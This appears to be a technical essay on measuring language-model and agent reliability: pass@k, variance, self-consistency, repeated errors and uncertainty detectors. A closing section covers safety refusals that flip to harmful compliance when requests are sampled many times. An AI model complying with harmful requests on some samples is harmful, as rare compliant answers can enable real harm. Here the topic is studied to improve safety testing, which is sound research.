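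Kimi-K3's 93.9% is also hard to use because someone has to notice which runs failed. Li and colleagues examined 79,853 failed trials from 12 models. In 81% of them, the agent had changed some records and then ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the final tool response also contained no explicit error. 43% of the failures left unintended extra changes in the database, which a retry would have to undo.

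Li and colleagues also trained Qwen3.8-27B on separate tasks, using the pass-or-fail verdict as the reward. This risk-neutral training raised pass@1 from 51.7% to 60.8%. The model also became more consistent, and its remaining failures became more concentrated on particular tasks. By the same calculation as in the table, within-task variance fell by about a quarter, from 0.133 to 0.100, while between-task variance rose from 0.117 to 0.138. The higher mean accounts for little of the fall, since it reduces the total variance by only about 5%.

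### Consistency as one dimension of reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measure outcome consistency as the average of (2p − 1)² over tasks. The measure is intended to be separate from capability, so it doesn't depend on whether the repeated result is good or bad. On the Thinkingbox data, it is about 0.86 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.51 for Kimi-K3. It would be above 0.99 for MiniMax-M2.5, which failed 504 of the 507 tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues argue that if an agent has a fixed, identifiable set of failures, it is easier to debug and to keep away from the tasks it fails than if it fails on different tasks each time. That seems right for an operator who can identify those tasks in advance, but it doesn't help a user whose request is one of them.

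With few runs, the measure is biased upwards by 4p(1 − p)/K per task, where K is the number of runs. With the five runs that Rabanser and colleagues used, model A would score 0.71 on average instead of its true value of 0.64, and an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of 0.

Their full scheme has twelve measures in four dimensions:

- Consistency covers outcomes, the sequence of actions and the resources used.
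- Robustness covers tool faults, changes in data formats and rewordings of the instructions.
- Predictability is how well the agent's stated confidence matches its success.
- Safety covers how often the agent breaks rules and how severe the violations are.

They applied the scheme to 15 models released over two years, on 26 τ-bench tasks with verified answers and on GAIA, a set of 165 questions that require web browsing and file handling. They set the temperature to zero wherever the model allowed it. For those models, the measured inconsistency comes from hardware rounding and the environment, and users who run them at higher temperatures might well see more inconsistency.

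Calibration, the match between confidence and average success, improved noticeably in recent models, and rule violations became rarer, but outcome consistency remained low and improved little. Most models scored near the maximum on robustness to tool faults and format changes, but their sensitivity to rewording varied widely. Larger models tended to be better calibrated, more robust and safer, but smaller ones were often at least as consistent. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways and so vary more from run to run. The evidence consists mainly of trends and group comparisons among 15 models, so it shows that the dimensions can diverge but not how strongly they are related.

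Low accuracy can also produce consistency. Some models became more consistent on GAIA's harder questions, probably because they failed them every time.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because they regard violations as a tail phenomenon that averaging would hide. But their safety score is itself an average. It is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and the mean severity of violations, which equals 1 minus the mean severity over all tasks. Their separate harm score is closer to a tail measure because it averages severity only over tasks with violations. However, the fraction of tasks included in that average depends on the agent. An agent that stopped committing minor violations but kept committing severe ones would get a worse harm score, even though it did nothing worse than before.

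### Repetition and rewording together

Some evaluations both vary the wording and repeat the runs. Gupta tested combinations of rewording and injected tool faults on 20 tasks, with two runs per setting. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the success rate fell from 96.9% with the original wording to 88.1% with the heaviest rewording. Two runs are too few to estimate how much results on any one task vary between identical runs, so the design measures the effect of rewording better than it measures that variation.

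A stricter rule would count a question as passed only if the model answers every repetition and every close variant of it correctly. This rule would not lower the score of a model whose errors all fall on the same few questions and their variants, as model B's do. So if a model scores lower under this rule than on single tries, some of its errors are on questions it can also get right. But the lower score would not be enough to tell whether the model's answers vary across repetitions or change with rewording, because a variant that the model fails every time also lowers the score.

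### Why runs of the same task differ

In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) investigated why an agent's runs of the same task differ. They used OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. One strong agent, Agent S3 with GPT-5, solved about 78% of tasks at least once in ten runs (pass@10) and about 36% in all ten (pass^10). The researchers removed possible causes of the variation one at a time, with three runs per task.

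Many of their changes also raised the success rate, so a higher pass^3 does not by itself show better consistency. Dividing pass^3 by pass@1 helps because it gives the chance that two more runs succeed given that one has. This chance is 0.81 for model A and 1 for model B.

| Change | Model | pass@1 | pass^3 | pass^3 / pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deterministic decoding | OpenCUA | 0.226 → 0.259 | 0.125 → 0.180 | 0.55 → 0.69 |
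| Deterministic decoding | UI-TARS-1.5 | 0.253 → 0.290 | 0.152 → 0.205 | 0.60 → 0.71 |
| Deterministic decoding | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.329 → 0.293 | 0.222 → 0.166 | 0.67 → 0.57 |
| Clearer instructions | GPT-5 | 0.576 → 0.681 | 0.454 → 0.576 | 0.79 → 0.85 |
| Clearer instructions | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.702 → 0.731 | 0.612 → 0.673 | 0.87 → 0.92 |
| Clearer instructions | Kimi K2.5 | 0.508 → 0.555 | 0.357 → 0.382 | 0.70 → 0.69 |
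| Plan from earlier runs | GPT-5 | 0.681 → 0.725 | 0.576 → 0.651 | 0.85 → 0.90 |
| Plan from earlier runs | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.731 → 0.730 | 0.673 → 0.662 | 0.92 → 0.91 |
| Plan from earlier runs | Kimi K2.5 | 0.555 → 0.563 | 0.382 → 0.424 | 0.69 → 0.75 |

Deterministic decoding, which combines temperature zero with software that prevents batching from changing the model's output, would make repeated runs identical if the model were the only source of variation. But when OpenCUA succeeded once under deterministic decoding, two more runs both succeeded only 69% of the time. The remaining variation must come from the environment, where a small difference on the screen can change what the agent does next. Deterministic decoding made Qwen less consistent, which would be odd if sampling only added noise. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues suggest that randomness helps an agent adapt when the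 environment changes slightly.

With cosmetic changes to the environment, Claude's pass^3 fell from 0.612 to 0.557. GPT-5's fell from 0.454 to 0.416, which was not statistically significant, and Kimi's hardly changed.

Ambiguous instructions are another cause. If a request allows two reasonable readings and the grader accepts only one, an agent that picks between them at random will pass some runs and fail others. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what the grading script checks. This raised both accuracy and the ratio for GPT-5 and Claude. For Kimi it raised accuracy but not the ratio, so Kimi succeeded more often without becoming more dependable on the tasks it could do. The gains would probably be smaller in real use, where there is no grading script to copy from.

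The last change targets the agent's choice of strategy. After several runs of a task, a model compared the successes with the failures and wrote a plan for later runs to follow. Two rounds of this helped GPT-5 and Kimi but not Claude. The plan drew on the true results of earlier runs, which a deployed agent would usually lack.

Pass^3 rose most when the agent could retry up to five times within each run and a simulated user explained what had gone wrong. Kimi's pass^3 rose from 0.357 to 0.634 with these explanations, and to 0.496 when the agent learned only that it had failed. An agent that can recognize and repair its failures can therefore turn a high pass@k into a high pass^k.

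### When trials share a hidden state

The formulas at the start of this section assume independent attempts. Attempts may instead share something the evaluator can't see, such as a stale cache, an overloaded server or a change to a website. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) proves what happens when the success probability p(ξ) depends on a shared hidden state ξ and the attempts are independent once that state is fixed. If R is the average of p(ξ), then

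pass^k = E[p(ξ)ᵏ] ≥ Rᵏ

pass@k = 1 − E[(1 − p(ξ))ᵏ] ≤ 1 − (1 − R)ᵏ

The functions pᵏ and (1 − p)ᵏ are both convex, so by Jensen's inequality their averages over ξ are at least as large as their values at R. For k of 2 or more, they are equal only if the hidden state doesn't affect p. Sharing a state therefore raises the chance that all attempts succeed and lowers the chance that at least one does.

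Suppose an agent always succeeds when a search tool is working well and succeeds 80% of the time when it is slow, and the tool is slow on half of all days. The agent's average success rate is 0.9. Eight attempts on independently chosen days would all succeed with probability 0.43, compared with 0.58 for eight attempts on the same day. The chance of at least one success in two attempts is 0.99 on independently chosen days and 0.98 on the same day. The estimator C(c, k) / C(n, k) is still correct for attempts that share a day, but it overstates how often attempts on different days would all succeed.

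*Measuring the Unmeasurable* recommends using the gap between the measured pass^k and Rᵏ to check for hidden dependence between trials. On a benchmark average, however, the gap can be large even when every trial is independent, because tasks differ in difficulty. At k = 2, the gap is E[p²] − (E[p])², the variance of p. If the trials are independent and p varies only by task, this is the between-prompt variance, which is 0 for model A and 0.09 for model B, as before. To detect dependence rather than differences in difficulty, an evaluator would have to compare sessions of the same task.

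At the extreme, a cache could return the first answer to every later attempt in a session. Model A would then pass every trial on about 90 tasks and fail every trial on about ten, so its results would look just like model B's. Pass^k and pass@k would both be about 0.9, and the measured within-prompt variance would be zero. Li and colleagues guard against part of this problem by giving each Thinkingbox trial its own isolated database and tool session. This isolation can't remove state shared outside the sandbox, such as a temporary fault in a model provider's service. Spreading the trials over several days would reveal such a fault, because different tasks would fail on different days.

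## Wrong answers that repeat

Checking a model's answer usually requires an answer key or a test, but anyone can ask the same question again and see whether the answers agree. In 2022, Xuezhi Wang and colleagues turned this into a method called self-consistency. The model answers the same prompt many times, writing out its reasoning each time, and a program returns the most common final answer. The idea is that mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers, while sound reasoning repeatedly leads to the right one.

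Voting helps only where the right answer is the model's most common one. Suppose a question has two possible answers and a model picks the right one with probability 0.6. The majority of 25 samples is then right with probability 0.85. If the model picks the right one with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability only 0.15. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, voting leaves the mean score at 0.5. Within-prompt variance falls from 0.24 to 0.13, so the voted answers are much more consistent, but the prompt-level CVaR at the 50% level drops from 0.40 to 0.15. Voting does better than this on most real questions, because a right answer with 40% of the votes still wins if the wrong answers are scattered.

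### Measuring agreement by meaning

Voting needs final answers that match exactly. For free text, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a measure that Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar had proposed a year earlier. It takes several sampled answers to one prompt and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, as judged by a separate language model. The semantic entropy is then

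SE(x) = −Σ_c P(c | x) log P(c | x)

where P(c | x) is the probability that a response to prompt x falls in group c. It is 0 when every answer means the same thing and grows as the answers spread over more groups.

*Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples that show how entropy can mislead a detector of wrong answers. Asked who sang "Thriller", a model answers "Michael Jackson" with probability 0.39 and "M. Jackson" with probability 0.19, and three other names get 0.34, 0.05 and 0.03. The entropy is 1.30 if the two spellings count as different answers and 0.94 if they count as one. Asked for the capital of the Australian state of Victoria, the model answers "Canberra" with probability 0.90, and four other answers, including the correct "Melbourne", share the rest. The entropy is 0.42, so a detector that flags high entropy would flag the correct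 "Michael Jackson" before the incorrect "Canberra".

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect only what they call confabulations, answers that are wrong and arbitrary. In the University of Oxford's announcement (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

Researchers now have many such measures. Fadeeva and colleagues sort them into those that use the model's token probabilities, those that ask the model how confident it is, and those that compare sampled answers. Some of the sampling measures assess one particular answer y* instead of the whole spread. The simplest is the average dissimilarity between y* and other answers to the same prompt:

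U(y* | x) = E[1 − s(y, y*)]

Here s measures similarity of meaning on a scale from 0 to 1. Estimates of U from a few samples are noisy, and for answers of two to four tokens, 30–50% of the samples repeat an earlier one. Fadeeva and colleagues replace random sampling with beam search, which finds a set of distinct, highly probable answers, and they weight each answer by its probability.

They tested how well each measure ranks wrong answers ahead of right ones, on a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 a perfect one. Averaged over six question-answering datasets, semantic entropy scored between 0.29 and 0.41, depending on the model. The best measure for each model, which always used beam search, scored 0.48 to 0.65 on base models but only 0.35 to 0.43 on the instruction-trained versions that most people use. Beam search estimates agreement more accurately, but it doesn't make agreement a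 better sign that an answer is correct. In the Canberra example, it lowers the confidence only from 1 (5 out of 5) to 0.9.

### Errors that survive sixteen answers

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how common mistakes like the Canberra one are. They took a model's greedy answer to each question and sampled 15 more at temperature 0.5, keeping the prompt's wording fixed. They call a wrong greedy answer a self-consistent error if all 16 answers have the same meaning, and an inconsistent error otherwise.

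Consistent and inconsistent errors don't quite match low and high score variance. A model that gives a different wrong answer each time makes inconsistent errors, even though its score is always 0. Fifteen failures in a row also don't prove that a model never succeeds, since a question with an 18% success rate would produce them about 5% of the time. Agreement between samples also depends on temperature. If "Canberra" were a single token with probability 0.90 at T = 1, all 15 samples would agree on it only 21% of the time. At T = 0.5, its probability would rise to 99.4%, and all 15 would agree 91% of the time.

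Tan and colleagues counted both kinds of error in five Qwen2.5 models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and four Llama 3 models, with 1 to 70 billion. The questions came from SciQ, which covers school science, and TriviaQA. Inconsistent errors fell sharply as the models grew, while self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. The number of self-consistent errors could stay about the same even if large and small models make different mistakes, because a larger model might correct some of these errors while giving other wrong answers more consistently.

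They then tested four families of error detector on four models with 7 to just over 12 billion parameters. In one test, each detector had to distinguish right answers from self-consistent errors. In a second test, it had to distinguish right answers from an equal number of inconsistent errors. The scores below, averaged over the four models and both datasets, give the probability that a detector rates a random wrong answer as more suspicious than a random right one, so 0.5 is chance.

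| Detector | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Asking the model if its answer is true | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| Probe, trained on the other dataset | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.83 | 0.92 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.81 | 0.91 |
| The same, with a second model | 0.86 | 0.94 |

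Semantic entropy was almost certain to fail here because the researchers selected errors on which all samples agree. Its value on these errors is about 0, and no correct answer can have a lower one. The drop in the other rows is more informative. A probe is a small neural network that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its answer is right, without needing repeated samples. It still did worse on the repeated errors, which suggests that the model's activations for these errors are also more like those for correct answers.

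The second model reads the first model's answer instead of answering the question itself. A second probe scores the second model's activations, and the detector takes a weighted average of the two probes' scores. Tan and colleagues tried this because different models seldom make the same mistakes. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error.

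Part of the gain may come from using a more knowledgeable model. On SciQ answers from Qwen2.5-7B, the original probe scored 0.825, a probe on Llama3.1-70B alone scored 0.874, and the two together scored 0.879. But adding a probe on the smaller Llama3.2-3B also raised the original score, to 0.845, even though that probe scored only 0.813 alone. Using a different model therefore does seem to help, even when that model is weaker. This benefit may not last, because other researchers have found that larger models' errors are more correlated, even across developers.

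### Bias, variance and "incoherence"

Tan and colleagues put each error in one of two boxes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, instead split the size of the error into a repeated part and a varying part:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the right one, and variance is the spread of its answers around that average. The average here is over one fixed model's repeated attempts at a task, whereas in statistics it is usually over models trained with different data or random seeds. Hägele and colleagues define incoherence as the variance's share of the error, and they sum both over questions before dividing.

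For a pass-or-fail score with success rate p, bias² is (1 − p)² and variance is p(1 − p), which add up to the failure rate, 1 − p. Incoherence over a set of prompts is therefore

Σ p(1 − p) / Σ (1 − p)

This is the chance that a retry succeeds after a randomly chosen failure. It is 0.9 for model A, which passes every prompt with probability 0.9, and 0 for model B, which always fails the same ten prompts. It also equals the mean score times the within-prompt share of the total variance. With the earlier Thinkingbox estimates, this formula gives about 0.30 for Kimi-K3 and 0.09 for GPT-6 Astra. The two models fail about equally often, but a retry after a failure would succeed more than three times as often for Kimi-K3.

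Hägele and colleagues use this kind of score for SWE-bench, where agents fix real software bugs and unit tests check the result. They ran each agent 30 times per task. On multiple-choice questions, they compare the model's probabilities for the options with the right answer, mainly using KL divergence:

error = KL(y‖f̄) + E[KL(f̄‖f)]

The first term is the bias and the second is the variance. Here y puts all its probability on the right option, f is the model's prediction on one attempt, and f̄ is a geometric average of the predictions, rescaled to sum to 1. This version also counts switching between wrong options as variance. With a squared-error version, a model that spreads its picks evenly over three wrong options has an incoherence of one third, although retrying would never produce the right option.

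The multiple-choice experiments also mix two sources of randomness. The model attempted each question 30 times, three times with each of ten random sets of worked examples placed before the question. Changing the examples changes the prompt, so the variance includes some sensitivity to the prompt as well as the variance within each prompt.

*Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critique posted online, objects to the term "incoherence" because a model with tiny variance and even tinier bias would count as highly incoherent while making almost no errors. The arithmetic supports the objection. If a model improves from a 50% to a 95% success rate on every question, its failures fall by nine-tenths, but its incoherence rises from 0.5 to 0.95. In reply, one of the researchers agreed that the term was confusing and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name.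 The revised paper uses "error-incoherence". Under either name, the ratio helps identify which kind of error a model makes, but not how much harm to expect.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Hägele and colleagues tested the 2025 models Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family. Incoherence was higher on questions that a model reasoned about for longer on average. This held on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and on SWE-bench, where they used the number of actions instead of reasoning length. On SWE-bench, o3-mini had the lowest incoherence on short runs but the steepest rise as runs got longer, while o4-mini started higher and rose less.

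Models also reason longer on harder questions, so difficulty could explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those shorter and longer than that question's median. The longer attempts had clearly higher incoherence and about the same accuracy. This rules out differences in difficulty between questions, but there may be other explanations, such as some questions having only one answer that a short argument can plausibly reach and several that long arguments can. When the researchers instead set a larger reasoning budget, accuracy rose, and incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4.

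The results for model size are more mixed. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the researchers grouped questions by the reasoning length of the largest Qwen3 model they tested, which has 32 billion parameters. As Qwen3 models grew, incoherence fell on the easy groups and stayed level or rose on the hardest. Bias fell at a similar rate in every group, but variance fell much more slowly on the hardest questions. If bias² shrinks in proportion to N⁻ᵃ and variance to N⁻ᵇ, where N is the number of parameters, then their ratio changes as

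variance / bias² ∝ Nᵃ⁻ᵇ

Incoherence therefore rises with size whenever a is larger than b, even though both kinds of error fall. In Gemma 3 models, incoherence similarly fell on four of five groups of questions and rose slightly on the hardest. Llama 3 showed no such rise on MMLU.

In a more artificial test, Hägele and colleagues trained small models (47,000 to 5 million parameters) to imitate a program that steps towards the minimum of a mathematical function. Bias fell much faster than variance as the models grew, so the larger models' outputs were close to correct on average but still scattered around the right point.

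Tan and colleagues found that repeated errors make up a growing share of error as models get larger. Their questions ask for short facts and need little reasoning, so they are closer to the easy groups on MMLU, where larger models' errors also became more repeatable. The two studies therefore don't necessarily conflict, but neither shows which kind of error will dominate when current models do long agent tasks. On Thinkingbox, only about 30% of the error is variance even for Kimi-K3, so most of it is repeated.

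### What remains when the variance is gone

Hägele and colleagues also collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged the stated probabilities over groups of up to 32. The variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, and the bias stayed the same, as theory predicts. If a model starts with a bias² of 0.10 and a variance of 0.20, averaging 32 answers cuts the variance to about 0.006 and the total error from 0.30 to about 0.106. Nearly all the remaining error comes from bias, the error that repeats across samples, and more samples would not reduce it. Agents often can't use averaging at all, because they can't make 32 attempts at an action that can't be undone.

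With a graded score, the variance can fall while the mean score on every prompt stays the same. The prompt-level tail then doesn't change, because it depends only on those means. With a pass-or-fail score, the variance can fall only if the success rate moves closer to 0 or 1. Whether the prompt-level tail gets better or worse then depends on whether success rates on the hardest prompts rise or fall, and in the voting example they fell.

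A simplified example with two invented models shows the pattern that Tan and colleagues found. On 100 questions, the smaller model is always right on 50, right half the time on 40, and gives the same wrong answer every time on 10. The larger model is always right on the first 90 but still fails the last 10, which makes it the same as model B.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 0.70 | 0.90 |
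| Within-prompt variance | 0.10 | 0 |
| Response-level CVaR, 10%, averaged over prompts | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Prompt-level CVaR, 20% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Prompt-level CVaR, 10% | 0 | 0 |

Everything improves with the larger model except the deepest tail, which consists entirely of self-consistent errors. The larger model's sampled answers always agree, so a developer who monitored only agreement would also lose the one warning sign available with the smaller model, disagreement between its answers.

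Training can correct some of these errors, but resampling can't. When Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B on office tasks, its bias² on Thinkingbox fell from about 0.35 to 0.29 by the formulas above, which accounts for nearly two-thirds of the drop in its failure rate. A model learns least from such training on tasks where every attempt fails, because identical rewards don't distinguish better attempts from worse ones.

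## Refusals of harmful requests under repeated sampling

A model that refuses a harmful request almost every time may still comply occasionally, and one compliant answer can be enough to do harm. Repeated sampling can expose these rare failures, unlike factual errors that a model makes every time. But safety benchmarks typically sample each request only once or a few times, which is too few to distinguish a model that always refuses from one that refuses 95% of the time.

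### How often refusals flip

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 plainly worded harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (0, 0.3, 0.7 and 1.0). Another language model labelled every response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Larsen's stability index is the share of a model's 20 responses to a request that have the most common label, so it equals 1 when all the labels match.

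The index measures how much responses to one prompt vary, but it pools responses from four temperatures, each of which is a different policy. The table therefore also gives the share of requests with mixed labels at a single temperature, where only the seed changed.

| Model | Mean stability index | Mixed labels, all 20 responses | Mixed labels, temperature 0 | Mixed labels, temperature 1 | Responses that refuse |
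|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.965 | 18.4% | 4.9% | 12.6% | 78.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.944 | 27.3% | 5.1% | 23.6% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.938 | 27.7% | 12.0% | 18.4% | 92.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.938 | 26.3% | 9.2% | 22.8% | 81.3% |

Gemma was the most consistent model and also refused least. About 7% of its responses complied fully, compared with 1% for Qwen3, which flipped more often. Four models are too few to show a trend between consistency and safety. Across the four, stability and full compliance were both lowest at temperature 1, where 3.0% of responses complied fully. Larsen suggests that some responses at that temperature were too incoherent to help anyone.

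Many of the flips involve partial compliance, which makes them less alarming. On average, 24.9% of requests had mixed labels, but this falls to 11.4% if partial compliance counts as refusal and to 17.8% if it counts as compliance. Flips were also concentrated in copyright requests, where it is less clear that the model should refuse. Of the 112 copyright requests, 89% had an index below 0.8, compared with none of the 15 requests about self-harm.

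The judge's inconsistency caused some of the label flips. At temperature 0, Qwen2.5 gave five identical responses to each of 154 requests, but the judge gave mixed labels for nine of those requests.

### Agreement with the majority

For Llama 3.1 8B, Larsen also found that a single response had the same label as the majority of all 20 responses 92.5% of the time. The majority label of three responses matched that of all 20 in 95.1% of cases, and the majority label of ten matched in 97.8%. When the reference was the majority label across five seeds at a fixed temperature, a single response agreed with it 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1.

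These are measures of consistency. If 17 of 20 responses to a request are refusals, a response drawn from the 20 matches the majority with probability 17/20, which is also the request's stability index. Ties aside, the 92.5% is therefore the mean stability index. (It differs from the 0.944 in the table because Larsen used a different judge for this analysis.) Agreement with the majority can hide a rare harmful answer. Suppose a model refuses a request 95% of the time. One response is a refusal with probability 0.95, and the majority of three is a refusal with probability 0.993, so the test appears more reliable with more samples. But the chance that at least one response complies rises from 5% to 14%. Larsen recommends three samples, or ten when pooling temperatures, which is reasonable for finding a model's usual behavior but far too few for finding its worst behavior.

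Most of the failures Larsen found were not rare. At least one of the 20 responses complied fully in 454 of the 3,504 model-request pairs, and in about half of those pairs the model complied at least half the time. With 20 responses per pair, Larsen's design would miss most requests with a compliance rate of 1% or less.

### Three samples or a hundred

*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) applies an idea from reliability engineering, where testers run electronics under heat or vibration to bring out faults sooner. Broadwater first tested four models on 90 prompts, with three samples each at temperature 0. A deeper test used 100 samples per prompt at temperature 0, 50 at 0.5 and 20 at 0.8. The main results are failure rates pooled across prompts and responses.

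Broadwater gives detailed results for two of the models at temperature 0:

| | GPT-OSS-20B | Gemma 3N E4B |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score, 3 samples | 0.989 | 0.978 |
| Failure rate, 100 samples | 7.8% | 19.5% |
| – harmful | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| – no explicit refusal | 0.5% | 14.1% |
| – incoherent | 6.1% | 0% |

The two models look almost equally safe with three samples, but with 100, Gemma fails 2.5 times as often as GPT-OSS. Broadwater concludes that shallow tests hide differences in reliability. But part of the contrast arises because the safety score gives half credit to a response that neither helps nor explicitly refuses, while the failure rate counts it as a full failure. Under the safety score, the 100-sample results would be about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma.

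The number of samples per prompt can't explain the remaining gaps of 0.06 and 0.10. Taking 100 samples per prompt instead of three reduces the noise in a model's average failure rate on fixed prompts but doesn't change its expected value. The gaps are also too large to be chance, since the standard error of a three-sample score here is at most about 0.017, so something else must have differed between the two tests.

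The share of prompts with no observed failures falls as each prompt is sampled more times. Model A, which fails 10% of the time on every prompt, would show no failures on 73% of prompts after three samples and on almost none after 100, while its average failure rate stayed at 10%. In Broadwater's tests, this share fell for all four models.

The evidence that deeper sampling changes the ranking of models is weaker. Broadwater (2026) states that the ranking changes in *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling*, a second paper on the same four models, but doesn't list the rankings. In the first paper, GPT-OSS stays ahead of Gemma at both depths under three definitions of failure: harmful responses only, harmful responses plus missing refusals, and both of those plus incoherent text. Broadwater also reports that 82% of prompt-model pairs had no failures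 in three samples, and that most estimates settled after about 20 to 50 samples. That many may be enough to estimate a failure rate of 10%, but not one of 0.1%.

### Testing at temperature zero

All four of Broadwater's models failed at temperature 0. In a preliminary test of Gemma on other prompts, the failure rate rose from 5.5% at temperature 0 to 7.6% at temperature 1. GPT-OSS's failure rate instead fell from about 8% at temperature 0 to 3% at 0.8.

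Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Stochastic CHAOS* that deterministic tests systematically understate the risk of rare harmful responses. Let q be the probability that a sampled response to a given prompt is harmful. If the greedy response is safe, a deterministic test records zero risk for that prompt, whatever q is. But a prompt with q = 0.01 has about a 15% chance of producing at least one harmful response in 16 independent samples, by the pass@k formula.

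The arithmetic is right, but the comparison changes both the decoding method and the number of samples. Switching from greedy decoding to sampling raises the risk on this prompt from 0 to 1%, and taking 16 samples instead of one raises it from 1% to 15%. A deterministic test can also overstate the risk of a single sampled response if the greedy response is harmful but most sampled responses are safe, which may be what happened with GPT-OSS. The simplest remedy is to test a model at the settings people will use.

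### What a clean record rules out

If a model fails on a prompt with probability r, it passes n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound after n clean trials is the value of r at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded, and the approximation is called the rule of three. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces one-sided bounds of this kind to Clopper and Pearson (1934).

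| Clean trials | Failure rate still possible (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 63% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

A prompt with no failures in 100 samples could still have a failure rate of about 3%. At that rate, another 100 samples would have a 95% chance of including at least one failure. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) gives the number of failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate ε at 95% confidence as log(0.05)/log(1 − ε). Ruling out a failure rate of one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such trials.

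Medical researchers face the same problem with complications that haven't yet occurred in a trial. Some of them recommend publishing the upper bound instead of just a zero, according to *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026). For language models, *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that when no sample is harmful, the lower bound is zero, so the test can't show that the model is unsafe either.

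The bound also differs between a single prompt and the average over prompts. Suppose 90 prompts are each sampled 100 times with no failures. Those 9,000 samples put the average failure rate over the 90 prompts below about 0.033% with 95% confidence. But the average would also be about 0.033% if one prompt failed 3% of the time and the other 89 never failed, so a low bound on the average can leave room for much higher failure rates on individual prompts. Neither the single-prompt bound nor the average bound covers prompts outside the test, which require extrapolation.

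### Ten thousand samples per request

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) sampled 10,000 responses at temperature 1 for each of 313 plain harmful requests. With a single greedy response, every model but the smallest Llama gave harmful answers to fewer than 1.6% of the requests. Repeated sampling raised the number of requests with at least one harmful answer by a factor of 6 to 60, depending on the model.

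A Llama model gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B at first, but to more of them after 1,000 samples per request. This could happen if, for example, one model answered harmfully 1% of the time on 5% of requests, a second did so 0.05% of the time on 20% of requests, and both always refused the rest. After 100 samples per request, the first would have given a harmful answer to 3.2% of requests and the second to 1.0%. After 10,000, the figures would be 5% and 20%. The first model would still produce five times as many harmful answers in total, so it would remain the worse choice if each user asks once.

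Deep sampling also magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge wrongly labels one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, about 63% of requests that receive only safe responses will have at least one labeled harmful in 10,000 samples. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that, after 100 responses to each of 50 unchanged requests, the share of requests with at least one failure was 50%, 80% or 100%, depending on the evaluation method. The method that gave 100% counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a failure, and some of the responses were incoherent.

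### Why new failures keep appearing

On any one prompt with harmful probability p, the chance of seeing no harmful response in k tries is (1 − p)ᵏ, which falls exponentially. It would be natural to expect the same of the average over prompts. But Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, show that the average can fall much more slowly, as a power of k. If f(p) is the density of harmful probabilities over prompts, the expected share of prompts with no harmful response after k tries is

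S(k) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp

The average probability that none of k sampled responses is harmful equals 1 minus the average pass@k, with a harmful response counted as a success. If p, the probability that a single response is harmful, is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across prompts, this average is 1/(k + 1), which approaches a power law for large k.

For a more general case, suppose that f(p) is close to C p^(b−1) when p is small, for some positive constants C and b. When k is large, prompts with p well above 1/k have almost all produced a harmful response, so only those with small p contribute to S(k). For these, (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e^(−kp). Substituting u = kp gives

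S(k) ≈ ∫₀^∞ C p^(b−1) e^(−kp) dp = C k^(−b) ∫₀^∞ u^(b−1) e^(−u) du

The last integral doesn't depend on k, so S(k) falls in proportion to k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove this for the negative logarithm of 1 − S(k), which is almost equal to S(k) when S(k) is small. Conversely, they prove that under mild conditions a power law in the average implies a density of this form near zero.

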